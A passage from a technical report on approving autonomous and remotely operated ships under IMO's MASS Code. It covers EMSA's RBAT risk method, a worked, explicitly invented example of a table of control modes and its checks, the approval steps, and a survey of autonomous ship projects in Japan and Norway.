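Few failures leave all eight steps available as layers of protection. If the software misjudges a route and nobody notices, nobody will take over with the joystick. For such navigation errors, Kvinnesland and colleagues count at most the first four steps as protection, and only as many of those as there are independent ways of detecting the problem. Losing all position data is much easier to notice, but the analyst then has to rely on the last four steps, which don't fully depend on knowing the position.

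Losing the link also makes most of the listed steps unavailable, since only steps 1, 2 and 5 can start without an operator. In the example, the emergency shutdown has its own last-resort communication channel, but the fault that cut the main link could disable that channel too, so this is worth checking.

### An inconsistency in the term "fallback state"

IMO defines a fallback state as a state the ship enters when it can't stay within its envelope. Paragraph 9.6.2 of the Code instead applies the term to the ship's systems, calling for systems that recover from failures and "continue operating at a reduced performance level (fallback state)".

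Paragraph 9.6.2 conflicts with the definition and paragraph 8.3.3. When the container ship loses its long-range radar, its detection system continues at reduced performance, which counts as a fallback state under paragraph 9.6.2 but only a degraded state under the other two. Entering a fallback state triggers alerts and a predefined response, so operators would get far too many of these alerts if every failed sensor counted.

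The wording in 9.6.2 is presumably a drafting error. The form for the ship's record supports the definition, because it calls for fallback states for the ship "as a whole, not individual functions or systems". A ConOps should use "reduced performance" for a system and keep "fallback state" for the ship.

### Finding the hazards in one control action

The company has to work out what can go wrong before it can decide which fallbacks a ship needs. IMO refers to several methods for this, including EMSA's RBAT. EMSA commissioned RBAT because, without specific rules, flag states might interpret safety differently and approve ships at different safety levels. After Part 1 of RBAT, covered earlier, the analyst looks for hazards, examines safeguards, evaluates the risk and decides how to control it.

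In the hazard analysis, the analyst checks each control action against eight guidewords:

- not provided;
- provided when not required;
- not fit for purpose;
- too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- too much or too little;
- stops too soon;
- applied too long;
- not followed or rejected.

The cause may be a random hardware fault, an operator's error, the environment or a deliberate attack. It may also be a *systematic* failure, which comes from a mistake in, for example, design or programming, or a *systemic* failure, in which parts of the system interact badly although none of them has broken. Eight guidewords and six kinds of cause make 48 combinations for each function, so analysts merge those with the same outcome and safeguards.

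Kvinnesland and colleagues use the example of adjusting speed in a harbour, which the propulsion control system performs:

| Item | Entry | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Guideword and unsafe condition | "Not provided": the ship fails to slow down | – |
| Condition that makes an accident possible | A structure on shore | High exposure |
| Operational restriction | Speed below 5 knots | – |
| Worst outcome for people | One serious injury, or several injuries | Significant |
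| Worst outcome for the ship and its schedule | Minor damage; less than a day's delay | Minor |

Exposure is high if the condition is present for more than 10% of the phase, medium for 1–10% and low below 1%. Severity for people has five levels: negligible, minor, significant, severe (one death or several serious injuries) and catastrophic (more than one death).

The analyst rates severity after taking the speed limit into account, which is questionable here because a ship that fails to slow down might enter the harbour well above 5 knots. The worst outcome in the example is hitting the dock at "transit speed". The limit reduces the harm only if the ship has already slowed to 5 knots when the fault occurs, so an analyst should add a scenario in which it hasn't.

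Small boats can also pose a greater risk than large ships. In another of the method's examples, the speed limit reduces the severity of a collision with a ship to "significant", but a collision with a rowing boat or small sailing boat is still "catastrophic" even at 5 knots. The ship meets such boats less often, but they may not appear on radar, so fewer safeguards may work.

### Counting the safeguards

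The analyst then lists what could stop the unsafe condition from becoming an accident. A system's built-in ability to detect a fault, isolate it and recover earns some credit. Each effective safeguard from outside the system raises the rating by one level:

| Independent safeguards | With built-in fault handling | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moderate | Low |
| 1 | Medium | Moderate |
| 2 | High | Medium |
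| 3 | Very high | High |
| 4 | Extremely high | Very high |

A safeguard counts only if it would prevent the accident being assessed, is in working order, survives the failure and doesn't depend on anything that has already failed. It must also detect the problem even when the faulty system raises no alarm. If a person has to act, they need enough information and time.

Suppose the container ship's propulsion control has built-in fault handling, which gives it a "moderate" rating. Three more safeguards seem to be available:

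- The remote operator could reverse the thrust with a joystick. This doesn't count, because the command would go through the propulsion control that has failed.
- The operator could cut power to the propulsion through a separate channel. This is independent, but the ship would keep gliding towards the quay, so it counts only if there is enough room to stop.
- The operator could drop the anchor. This counts if the seabed is suitable and the anchor can stop the ship in time.

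The operator may have only one way of noticing the fault, such as seeing on camera that the ship isn't slowing. In that case the power cut and the anchor count as one safeguard, because both depend on the operator noticing the fault. The rating is therefore "medium", although the designers could list three safeguards.

The form of supervision also affects the rating. According to Kvinnesland and colleagues, having an operator on call instead of on continuous watch may lower the rating by one level in many scenarios. The rating may also drop when one operator has to watch two ships entering port at the same time.

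### From a risk level to a requirement

The analyst evaluates the risk by combining severity with the rating of the safeguards, using a separate matrix for each level of exposure. The company must reduce a high risk whatever the cost. It must reduce a medium risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth, and it can accept a low risk as it is.

In a worked example, a ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. The collision and grounding avoidance system could prompt an evasive manoeuvre, a remote operator could notice the danger on camera or radar, or the electronic chart could sound an alarm. The avoidance system and the chart alarm might share a weakness, so the analysts counted only two of the three safeguards. With built-in fault handling, the rating was "high" and the remaining risk was medium.

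Medium risks are common because independent safeguards are hard to find. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest comparing such a scenario with the same failure on a ship with a normal crew, and say the risk may be acceptable if the two are equivalent. This fits IMO's aim of matching the safety of a conventional ship, but the comparison has to include what a crew could do on the spot, such as starting a pump by hand.

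To control a risk, the company can add a safeguard, remove the hazard, restrict the operation or make the system more reliable. The restrictions, safeguards and assumptions that the analysis relies on become safety requirements. For example, if the analyst assumed that two programs don't share a processor, somebody has to check this when the company buys the equipment.

### What the trials found

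EMSA's 2022 report describes trials of the method on three designs: the Norwegian container ships, a fleet of ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and three larger ferries with a crew on the bridge and remotely controlled machinery. DNV's own specialists applied it in workshops. They concluded that it could identify and address the main challenges of autonomous ships but needed changes to distinguish more accurately between levels of risk. Much of the follow-up work concerned how to judge whether a safeguard is independent of the system that has failed.

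*RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) describes how the method changed after further tests and use in real projects. Analysing safeguards proved the hardest part, so DNV added a good deal of guidance. Analysts originally had to state whether each failure would be evident when it occurred. They now assume that any failure might not be, which is safer because designers can't foresee every fault. The current method also includes exposure in the risk level, whereas the 2022 version used only severity and the strength of the safeguards.

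The trials are good evidence that specialists can use the method to raise useful questions about a design, but they give little evidence that its risk levels are right, because the team that developed the method also tested it and the designs had no operating record to compare with the results. A stronger test would be for several independent teams to analyse the same ship and compare their ratings. This would also show whether the method helps different flag states reach similar decisions, which was EMSA's reason for commissioning it.

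### Comparison with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which IMO also lists, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen. Most of RBAT's guidewords closely resemble STPA's categories of unsafe control actions.

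STPA is better suited than RBAT to finding problems between parts that each work correctly, such as the dangerous handovers mentioned earlier. An RBAT analyst examines one function at a time and assumes that the related functions work as intended. RBAT lists systemic failures as possible causes, but this assumption makes them easier to miss.

RBAT gives each scenario a risk level, which an Administration can compare with agreed criteria. STPA produces a list of safety constraints but doesn't rank them or show whether two fallbacks are enough. A company could use STPA to examine handovers and RBAT to check the fallbacks, though doing both would take more work.

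Neither method normally requires a probability of software failure. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that experts considered probabilities unsuitable for systematic failures. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a worn bearing from many similar bearings, but a programming error may be present from the first day and have no effect until a particular combination of events occurs.

Kvinnesland and colleagues include a conventional matrix for cases where a probability can be justified. In that matrix, the risk of a "significant" accident is low only if the unsafe condition occurs less than once in 1,000 years. Proving this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, combined across all ships using the system. A software update could make much of that experience irrelevant.

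Counting safeguards avoids the calculation but still depends on how reliable each safeguard is. Kvinnesland and colleagues let an ordinary safeguard add one level, a rule they based on IEC 61511, a process-industry safety standard in which each level represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. If a level in RBAT represents the same reduction, a safeguard has to work about nine times out of ten. In the Newcastle University experiment described earlier, only 18 of 60 seafarers recognised that their gyrocompass was drifting, though they were also doing paperwork. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a more detailed analysis of the operator's actions when success is uncertain. A company that counts a remote operator as a safeguard against a failure should also test operators on that failure, without warning and using the displays they will use at work.

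## Worked example: writing and approving a table of modes

The ship in this example and all its figures are invented. It is a container ship of 2,800 gross tonnage with no regular crew, and it sails between two ports in neighbouring countries. The route crosses a border because chapter I of SOLAS, which determines whether the Code applies, covers international voyages. One remote operations centre serves the ship.

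The route is 60 nautical miles long, with a five-mile fairway at each end and 50 miles of coast between them. The ship spends about 38 minutes in each fairway at 8 knots and just over four hours on the coastal stretch at 12 knots. The voyage therefore has three phases: departure, from the berth to the outer buoy of the first fairway; coastal passage, from that buoy to the outer buoy of the second fairway; and berthing, from the second buoy to the quay.

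Each shift in the centre has a master, a navigator (remote operator 1) and an engineer (remote operator 2). Four others can join the ship temporarily: a second master, a crew leader trained in firefighting, and two crew members who handle the ropes in port or make repairs at sea.

The company wants three modes:

- **Mode 1, software supervised from shore.** Nobody is on board. Software steers while remote operator 1 watches continuously.
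- **Mode 2, direct remote control.** Nobody is on board. Remote operator 1 steers.
- **Mode 3, temporary crew.** The four people are on board, and one of them is the master.

An ordinary voyage uses the modes in the order 3, 2, 1, 2, 3. The temporary crew casts off and leaves by launch at the harbour entrance. Remote operator 1 steers down the fairway and hands over to the software at the outer buoy. At the destination, the same steps happen in reverse.

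### What a mode assigns

A mode assigns to each function in each phase a performer, a supervisor and their locations. For a mode *m*, a phase *p* and a function *f*:

*m*(*p*, *f*) = (performer, performer's location; supervisor, supervisor's location)

For example:

Mode 1(coastal passage, collision avoidance) = (software, on board; remote operator 1, centre)

The company lists five functions: collision avoidance, route execution, engine monitoring, mooring and fire response. With three phases and three modes, the table has 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 cells to fill or rule out.

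The tables in IMO's form for the ship's record have one column for the performer and location and another for the supervisor and location. They have no column for the last item in paragraph 8.6.2, the other systems and personnel involved. Kvinnesland and colleagues list these systems and personnel too. They count a system as involved if its failure would make the control action go wrong or become unavailable. When the propulsion control system adjusts a ship's speed, for instance, the navigation system and the power supply are also involved. A company can keep this wider table in its ConOps and copy the shorter version into the record.

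### Ruling out 15 of the 45 cells

Some cells describe arrangements that the ship cannot use or should not use:

| Cells | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance and route execution in mode 1, during departure and berthing | 4 | The software's operational design domain does not include fairways or harbours |
| Mooring in modes 1 and 2, during departure and berthing | 4 | This ship's ropes need people on board |
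| Mooring in all three modes, during the coastal passage | 3 | There is no quay; anchoring is a separate function |
| Engine monitoring and fire response in mode 1, during departure and berthing | 4 | The rest of the mode is unusable in these phases |

A mode is a state of the whole ship, so the ship can't be in mode 1 in a phase where nothing in that mode can steer it. This rules out the last four cells, even though they would work on their own. Software can watch an engine in a harbour as well as at sea.

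A mode can sometimes be used even if one of its cells is empty. Nobody can moor the ship in mode 2, for example, but the ship can still use mode 2 in the fairway, where it doesn't moor. The company therefore has to state which functions a mode needs throughout a phase and which it needs only at certain moments. In this example, every mode needs collision avoidance, route execution, engine monitoring and fire response at all times.

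This leaves 30 cells in seven usable combinations of phase and mode: modes 2 and 3 during departure, all three during the coastal passage, and modes 2 and 3 during berthing. The master must be on board whenever anyone else is, so any visit by a technician puts the ship in mode 3.

### The finished table

Departure and berthing have the same entries, so one table can serve for both here, although the record would show them separately.

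**Departure and berthing**

| Function | Mode | Performer and location | Supervisor and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1 | Not allowed | – |
| | 2 | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, centre |
| | 3 | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, on board |
| Route execution | 1 | Not allowed | – |
| | 2 | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, centre |
| | 3 | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, on board |
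| Engine monitoring | 1 | Not allowed | – |
| | 2 | Software, on board | Remote operator 2, centre |
| | 3 | Software, on board | Remote operator 2, centre |
| Mooring | 1 | Not allowed | – |
| | 2 | Not allowed | – |
| | 3 | Two crew members, on board | Master, on board |
| Fire response | 1 | Not allowed | – |
| | 2 | Software, on board | Remote operator 2, centre |
| | 3 | Crew leader, on board | Master, on board |

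**Coastal passage**

| Function | Mode | Performer and location | Supervisor and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1 | Software, on board | Remote operator 1, centre |
| | 2 | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, centre |
| | 3 | Software, on board | Master, on board |
| Route execution | 1 | Software, on board | Remote operator 1, centre |
| | 2 | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, centre |
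| | 3 | Software, on board | Master, on board |
| Engine monitoring | 1, 2 and 3 | Software, on board | Remote operator 2, centre |
| Mooring | 1, 2 and 3 | Not allowed | – |
| Fire response | 1 and 2 | Software, on board | Remote operator 2, centre |
| | 3 | Crew leader, on board | Master, on board |

In mode 3, steering has a different performer at sea than in port, so the formula includes the phase as well as the function.

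### When the mode changes

| Change | Conditions | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2, leaving port | Ropes on board; waves below 1.5 metres for the launch; both communication links working; everyone off the ship, the master last | Master in the centre |
| 2 to 1, after the fairway | Outer buoy passed; fewer than 6 ships within 6 nautical miles for 15 minutes; both radars working | Remote operator 1, with the master's approval |
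| 1 to 2, at sea | More than 8 ships within 6 nautical miles for one minute, or a radar fails | Remote operator 1 |
| 1 to 2, before the fairway | Two nautical miles before the outer buoy | Remote operator 1 |
| 2 to 3, entering port | Waves below 1.5 metres; speed below 5 knots; the master boards first and confirms that the controls on board work | Master on board |
| 1 or 2 to 3, at sea | Same as entering port | Master on board |
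| 3 to 1 or 2, at sea | Everyone off the ship, the master last; repaired machines tested and unlocked; all limits for the new mode met | Master in the centre |

The master boards first and leaves last so that nobody is ever on board without a master. The master in the centre should be following the ship well before the launch comes alongside to take the crew off.

Unlocking the machines is a condition for returning to mode 1 because the ship's software can't start a pump that a technician has left locked.

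### Checking for one controller, with a planted error

The company can run five checks on the table. The first is to confirm that no piece of equipment has more than one performer controlling it at a time.

Suppose the writer of an earlier draft decided that the master on board was the best person to avoid collisions in port, because the master can look out of the window. The draft had these entries for berthing in mode 3:

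| Function | Performer and location | Supervisor and location |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Master, on board | Remote operator 1, centre |
| Route execution | Remote operator 1, centre | Master, on board |

The draft allows conflicting rudder orders, even though each line names one performer and a different supervisor. For example, if the fairway bends to port just as a ferry approaches, remote operator 1 could order the rudder to port to follow the bend while the master orders it to starboard to avoid the ferry.

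Reading the table line by line does not reveal the error. The company has to list the equipment and find every function that gives it orders:

| Equipment | Functions that give it orders | Performers in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder | Collision avoidance, route execution | Master; remote operator 1 |
| Engine | Collision avoidance, route execution, engine monitoring | Master; remote operator 1; software |
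| Winches | Mooring | Two crew members |

The rudder has two controllers in two places, which breaks IMO's condition of a single control location. The finished table assigns both functions to remote operator 1, with the master supervising. Assigning both to the master would also work, but the master would then have to steer while supervising the ropes.

After this correction, the engine still has two controllers. Remote operator 1 sets its power, but the monitoring software can shut it down to prevent damage. The software should keep that ability because it may have to act faster than a person can. But Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that such a protection can cut power when a safety measure needs full power. The ConOps therefore has to specify which order takes priority. In the fairway, for example, the software might warn remote operator 1 and wait 60 seconds before shutting down an overheating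 engine, because losing the engine there could put the ship aground.

The first check therefore requires that, in each phase and mode, the same performer carries out all functions that give orders to the same equipment, or that the ConOps specifies whose order takes priority.

### Checking the supervisors and the number of people

The second check is whether each supervisor has the information and controls to intervene. Kvinnesland and colleagues also require the supervisor to be independent of the performer. Remote operator 1 can supervise the software in mode 1 but is steering in mode 2, so the master in the centre must supervise in that mode. The master needs a separate screen and a way to override the operator. In mode 3, the master on board needs a control position on the bridge, with an override that works without the shore link.

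The third check is whether there are enough people. In its 2020 framework, EMSA adopts principles from a study by Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh. Under these principles, an agent must be able to perform its assigned functions individually and all together, and people must also be able to manage the coordination that dividing the work creates. The company therefore reads the table one person at a time.

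| Mode | People needed in the centre | People needed on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

In mode 3, four people are on board in case of fire. Mooring needs one person at the bow and one at the stern. If the crew leader took one of these positions, a fire alarm would leave that end of the ship unattended while the ship was only half tied up.

Mode 3 needs two people in the centre because remote operator 1 steers in port. During a repair at sea, the software steers and the master on board supervises, so remote operator 1 has nothing to do for this ship. The minimum crew document sets a number for each mode rather than each phase, so the busiest phase determines the number.

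This check also shows that mode 3 needs a time limit, because the only master on board has to watch the software continuously during a repair at sea and can't do so all day. The company sets the maximum at six hours, which is enough for a whole voyage of about five and a half hours. A longer repair would need a second qualified officer on board.

### Checking the link and the exits

The fourth check covers the communication link. Remote operator 1 needs 26 megabits per second to steer and 5 to supervise, and each of the ship's two independent links provides 30 along the whole route.

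Mode 3 needs all 26 megabits because remote operator 1 still steers in port. A company could easily underestimate this requirement because there is a master on board. Using a 5-megabit link on the coastal passage to save money would also be risky. It would be enough for mode 1, but the ship could not switch to mode 2 when traffic became too heavy for the software.

In the fifth check, every usable combination of phase and mode needs an exit that still works after the failure that made it necessary. The company tries each likely failure in turn:

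| Phase and mode | Both links or the centre fail | Waves are too high for the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Departure, mode 3 | The master steers back to the berth | The crew stays on board for the whole voyage |
| Departure or berthing, mode 2 | The ship falls back to a waiting area | An arriving ship waits at anchor |
| Coastal passage, mode 1 or 2 | The ship falls back and holds its position | No effect, unless a repair is urgent |
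| Coastal passage, mode 3 | The master continues to supervise the software, then steers into port | The crew stays on board until port |
| Berthing, mode 3 | The master steers to the berth or anchors | No effect, because the crew is already on board |

High waves would be easy to overlook because they don't damage the ship or its software, but they can stop the temporary crew from boarding or leaving. In mode 2, an arriving ship can't berth until this crew boards, so it could wait at anchor for a day or more and needs enough battery power or fuel to last that long. When the ship is leaving port, the crew may have to stay on board for the whole voyage, so they need food, somewhere to rest and a way home from the other port.

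If the centre fails while the ship is in port in mode 3, the master has to steer. The company lists this arrangement as a fallback response rather than as a mode in the table. The master can't steer and supervise the ropes at the same time, so the crew leader supervises them.

Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend keeping a register of every normal and fallback state a ship can be in. For each state, it should list the phases in which the state is available, the systems it needs, how people are involved, and any limits on time, fuel or staff. With the three modes in the same register, an analyst could filter for every state that needs the link and see which exits would become unavailable together if the link failed.

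The five checks can still miss a dangerous entry. Suppose the writer copies the line for fire response from mode 2 into mode 3, so that software releases the extinguishing gas under the supervision of remote operator 2. The entry passes because it has one controller, a supervisor with an override, enough people, a good link and an exit, but the gas could kill the crew. To catch this, somebody has to compare the finished table with the Code's chapter on each function, including fire protection.

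### The five steps of approval

The company now takes its table to the Administration. IMO sets out five steps, which can overlap:

| Step | Main documents | What happens to the table of modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | ConOps, first design documents, high-level risk assessment, approval basis, register of actions | The company proposes phases, functions and modes |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, updated ConOps and design documents, task allocation summary, regulatory gap analysis, test plan | The company fills or rules out every cell |
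| 3. Testing and simulation | Procedures before each test, reports afterwards | The company corrects entries that fail |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, evidence from tests, summary of why the ship is safe enough | The table becomes part of the ship's record |
| 5. Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept changes | The company reassesses the affected entries |

The *approval basis* is a document that sets out the requirements the ship has to meet. It starts as an outline in step 1 and becomes more detailed as the design does. The *register of actions* lists what remains to be done and by whom.

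The *regulatory gap analysis* lists and justifies each departure from the existing rules. For this ship, one entry would be the requirement for a watchkeeping officer to be on the bridge, together with the Administration's decision to treat the centre as directly associated with the bridge. The company should keep updating the analysis until final approval, although IMO's summary table lists it only under step 2. IMO does not expect the step 2 version to cover every rule, and the final record has to include the authorised departures.

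EMSA's RBAT is most useful in step 2, since EMSA commissioned it to help EU governments analyse and approve preliminary designs. The Administration and the company must also agree on specific criteria for judging the results, because the general aim of matching a conventional ship's safety is too vague to test.

In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot argues that getting from a goal in the Code to evidence that a ship meets it is harder than writing the Code was. (IMarEST is a professional body for marine engineers, scientists and technologists.) Talbot wants companies to be able to trace each requirement through the functions that meet it to the evidence, and to the people who supply and accept that evidence. For one entry in this ship's table, the trace might be:

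| Part of the trace | Remote operator 1 supervises collision avoidance in mode 1 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The operator can understand, check and override the software in time |
| What meets it | A display of the planned turn; an independent override |
| Evidence | Unannounced takeovers in a simulator, then at sea |
| Who supplies the evidence | The equipment maker and the company |
| Who accepts it | The Administration, or an organisation acting for it |

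Doing this for all 30 cells is a lot of work, but many cells can share evidence. The work also shows where nobody has agreed to supply a piece of evidence, which is better to discover in step 2 than just before final approval. IMarEST warns that the industry could fragment if every company, supplier and regulator translates the Code in its own way. A second Administration might then reject evidence that the first had accepted.

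### Simulation, sea trials and provisional certificates

The test plan from step 2 covers *verification*, which checks that the ship and its systems meet their technical requirements, and *validation*, which shows that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operations. According to IMO, the plan should take into account high-risk functions, faults, cyber security, fallback states, and unexpected inputs, including inputs in the wrong order or at the wrong time. It should also ensure that the tests don't create new hazards.

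For this ship, the simulations should cover ordinary steering, every line of the switching table and every exit. For instance, the company could simulate a radar failure just as remote operator 1 is handing over to the software at the outer buoy. It should also test values close to each limit, such as seven, eight and nine ships within six miles.

Full-scale tests must take place at sea, before the ship has its final certificates, so the Administration can issue provisional certificates to the ship and the centre. Before it does, the individual systems must pass their tests, the Administration must accept any simulation results, and the company must update the design documents to match. Each provisional certificate limits testing to a set period and area. The ship can begin operating during this period, so it could presumably carry cargo on some of its trials.

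IMO expects extra protection during these trials and suggests using different modes from those in the final design. The company could add a trial mode in which the software steers, remote operator 1 supervises from the centre, and a full navigating crew stands by on the bridge. This would be a sensible start, but it can't prove that mode 1 is safe, because crew members might smell smoke, tighten a loose fitting or restart a pump without anyone recording that the ship had needed them. The last trials should therefore have nobody on board, perhaps with the master and crew following in another boat.

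### The final certificates and the record

The company must complete the tests before the initial survey, when an inspector examines and tests the ship's functions and its connection to the centre. If the results are satisfactory, the ship receives a MASS Safety Certificate, and the centre receives a MASS ROC Certificate for operating that ship.

The ship's certificate has a box for each of the Code's nine chapters on particular functions, to show which ones the ship complied with. One box covers anchoring, towing and mooring together. It would apply to this ship because the ship has to be able to anchor without a crew, even though people handle its mooring ropes. A reader would have to look at the record to see that difference.

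The record describes the ConOps, including the table of modes, its limits and the fallback states. It also contains the survey requirements, the task allocation summary, the authorised departures from the rules and the list of approved centres. A separate record for the centre describes its operational restrictions and communication equipment.

Both certificates depend on regular surveys, and they lapse if the ship changes flag. If the centre's certificate lapses or the Administration withdraws it, the Administration has to review the effect on the ship's certificate. On this ship, remote operator 1 steers during departure and berthing in every usable mode, so without an approved centre the ship has no approved way to leave port. A company with only one centre might therefore want approval for a fourth mode in which the master on board steers.

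Annual surveys include operational records, as appropriate, so an inspector could check whether the ship stayed within its approved modes. IMO wants the logged data to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the ship, its software and its remote operators did, but the minimum storage period is 30 days. A company that kept the data only that long would have none from the first 11 months or so after the previous survey. Keeping a list of mode changes for several years would take very little storage.

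### Reassessment after a software update

Suppose the supplier releases a new version of the navigation software that detects small boats at 2.5 nautical miles instead of 1.5. The company has to re-evaluate the ConOps, even though the update is an improvement.

First, it finds the affected cells. Four are for collision avoidance and route execution during the coastal passage, which the software performs in modes 1 and 3. The software also tracks other ships on remote operator 1's display, so it is one of the "other systems involved" whenever the operator steers. This adds ten cells, for two functions in each of five combinations of phase and mode. A company that had copied only the columns in the record's form would miss these ten.

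The new version also affects the switching table, because the software counts the ships within six miles. If the new version detects more small boats and includes them, the count will reach the limit of eight more often, and remote operator 1 will have to take over more often.

If the ConOps changes as a result, the company repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment, and the Administration may decide how much work that requires. The company also has to test whether the ship's updated software still works with the control stations ashore.

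Major changes require an additional survey. IMO's examples of major changes include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability of any software system", which could describe almost any update. Requiring a survey after every minor correction would discourage companies from installing security fixes promptly, so the company and the Administration should agree beforehand which kinds of update need a survey.

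With the better detection range, the company may also want to let remote operator 1 be on call in mode 1 instead of watching continuously. The timing rule might now allow this, but it would change how the operator supervises the ship, so the company would have to assess it as a separate change, with its own tests of how quickly operators respond.

### Adding a second ship to the centre

Suppose the company buys an identical ship for the same route and wants the same three people ashore to operate both. The second ship can use the same table of modes, and the table passes all five checks for each ship considered separately.

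The people check has to cover both ships together. Each ship can be in any of seven combinations of phase and mode, so the pair can be in any of 7 × 7 = 49. Remote operator 1 steers in five of the seven combinations, watches the software in one, and has no task in the last, mode 3 at sea.

| What remote operator 1 would have to do | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Steer both ships | 5 × 5 = 25 |
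| Steer one ship and watch the other | 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 |
| Watch both ships | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Attend to one ship at most | 13 |

These possibilities are not equally likely, and the company could try to avoid the worst ones by changing the timetable. But remote operator 1 has to steer the second ship to leave out of port while the first is already under way. So on ordinary voyages, a single navigator is enough only if one ship stays in port until the other has arrived. Otherwise the centre needs a second navigator on every shift, which means about four more employees if it runs day and night.

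The master in the centre also supervises whenever an operator steers in mode 2. Two ships in mode 2 at once would divide the master's attention, so the company should schedule the ships to avoid this or have a second master available. Kvinnesland and colleagues include a step for testing how such cases affect the risk level, both when the two ships enter the same phase and when they enter different ones.

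The second ship needs its own certificates and crewing documents, and the centre now needs a plan for sharing its watchkeepers between the two ships. The centre's internet connection must also carry 52 megabits per second when both ships are under direct remote control, even after a single failure.

Some of the earlier work may be reusable. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for a generic remote centre, so that analysts don't have to start again for each pairing of ship and centre. It would suit this case well because the ships are identical and connect to the centre in the same way. But the database is still a concept, and an analysis of either ship alone would not show hazards that come from sharing one operator between two ships.

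The first ship's approval also needs review. It rested on the assumption that remote operator 1 has no other ship to look after, which the ship's table never mentioned. The company can make this assumption explicit by specifying how many ships each person may handle in each mode, under the operational limits in the centre's record.

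## How ships on trial and in service divide the work

Companies in Japan and Norway already run ships on which software, or people ashore, do part of the crew's work. These ships sail domestic routes, so the MASS Code doesn't cover them, but the questions in paragraph 8.6.2 of the Code are still a good way to compare them. The companies mostly describe their arrangements in slides and press releases.

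The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to relieve a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents. The programme's second stage has two shore centres and four ships. According to the foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026), all four ships had passed government inspection by the end of March 2026.

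| Ship | Type and gross tonnage | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry, 942 | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima island | December 2025 |
| *Genbu* | New container ship, 5,689 | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Cargo ship for vehicles, 11,413 | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

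In Norway, the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* carries fertiliser from a factory to the port of Brevik. Two other electric ships, *Marit* and *Therese*, carry goods for the food wholesaler ASKO between Moss and Horten. The company Massterly monitors all three from a centre in Horten.

Ocean Infinity runs survey and surveillance vessels, some without crews. The South Korean shipowner Polaris Shipping is studying whether a large ore carrier could cross the open ocean with nobody on the bridge.

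| Project | Planned mode | Mode in use | People on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGURI2040 | Software steers along the coast with the bridge empty | Software steers under set conditions; the crew keeps watch | Crew on all four ships; eight or nine on *Genbu* |
| *Yara Birkeland* | Remote operation in 2019, fully autonomous from 2020 | Bridge crew supervises; a technician ashore supports three ships in a trial | Two planned, down from five |
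| Ocean Infinity's surveillance vessels | Oversight from shore | The same, according to the company | Possibly none |
| Polaris ore carrier | Bridge empty in open ocean under set conditions | None; the project is a concept study | Crew stays on board |

### What the software does

Software does much of the watchkeeping on the Japanese ships, but not all. *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison of the four ships on the Japanese transport ministry's website, dates from before *Genbu* was completed. All four ships use radar and AIS to detect other ships, and have a "planner", a program that works out routes to avoid collisions and groundings. *Genbu* and *Hokuren Maru No. 2* also have all-round cameras, while *Mikage* has a 180-degree camera view for the software and a separate all-round display that isn't connected to the planner. On the ferry, people rather than cameras keep the visual lookout.

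On all four ships, people also identify other vessels' lights, day shapes and light signals, and listen for sound signals and radio calls. Lights and shapes can show that a vessel is fishing or can't manoeuvre, which affects who has to give way. A table of control actions would therefore need to list both software and a crew member under "acquiring information". With this equipment, the bridge could be empty only if somebody looked and listened from elsewhere.

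In its December 2025 notice on the ferry's certificate, the ministry states that seafarers are always on board for now and that they handle the radio and monitor lights and shapes. The Nippon Foundation describes the same ship as "Level 4", a term from self-driving cars for automation that needs no human intervention under certain conditions. Both descriptions can be true only if "human intervention" excludes the lookout, which readers of the foundation's press release would probably not guess.

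The DFFAS+ Consortium's *DFFAS+ 概要説明*, a set of slides by the companies developing the Japanese system, describes the planned division of work on *Genbu* in more detail. The software plots other ships and displays areas where a collision could occur, and a person checks its analysis. A shore centre helps to prepare the voyage plan, the software proposes turns to avoid collisions, and a person approves both. The software then controls the rudder, speed and thrusters. Under the plan, people do some of their tasks only in emergencies.

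Software can also handle parts of a port call that are difficult for people. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that *Genbu* docked and undocked autonomously at a pier in Tokyo in March 2026. Kongsberg, which supplies *Yara Birkeland*'s technology, says robot arms moor and unmoor that ship. A company with such equipment could fill the mooring cells ruled out in the previous section's example.

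Before a planner can go into service in Japan, it has to pass tests in simulated traffic. JSTRA describes four groups of scenarios: basic encounters, intermediate encounters, traffic from real sea areas, and past accidents. Experts then judge the results on paper and, where necessary, in a simulator that reproduces the view from the bridge. They can reject a manoeuvre that is legal and avoids a collision but would alarm other ships.

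Ocean Infinity has instead moved survey work ashore. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive of the company, lists tasks that it now does from shore for its lean-crewed survey ships, including controlling survey equipment, placing sensors on the seabed, watching for marine mammals and checking data. None of these tasks involves steering the ship or running its engines, so many of a survey ship's specialists can work ashore without any change to its navigation.

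### Who supervises, and from where

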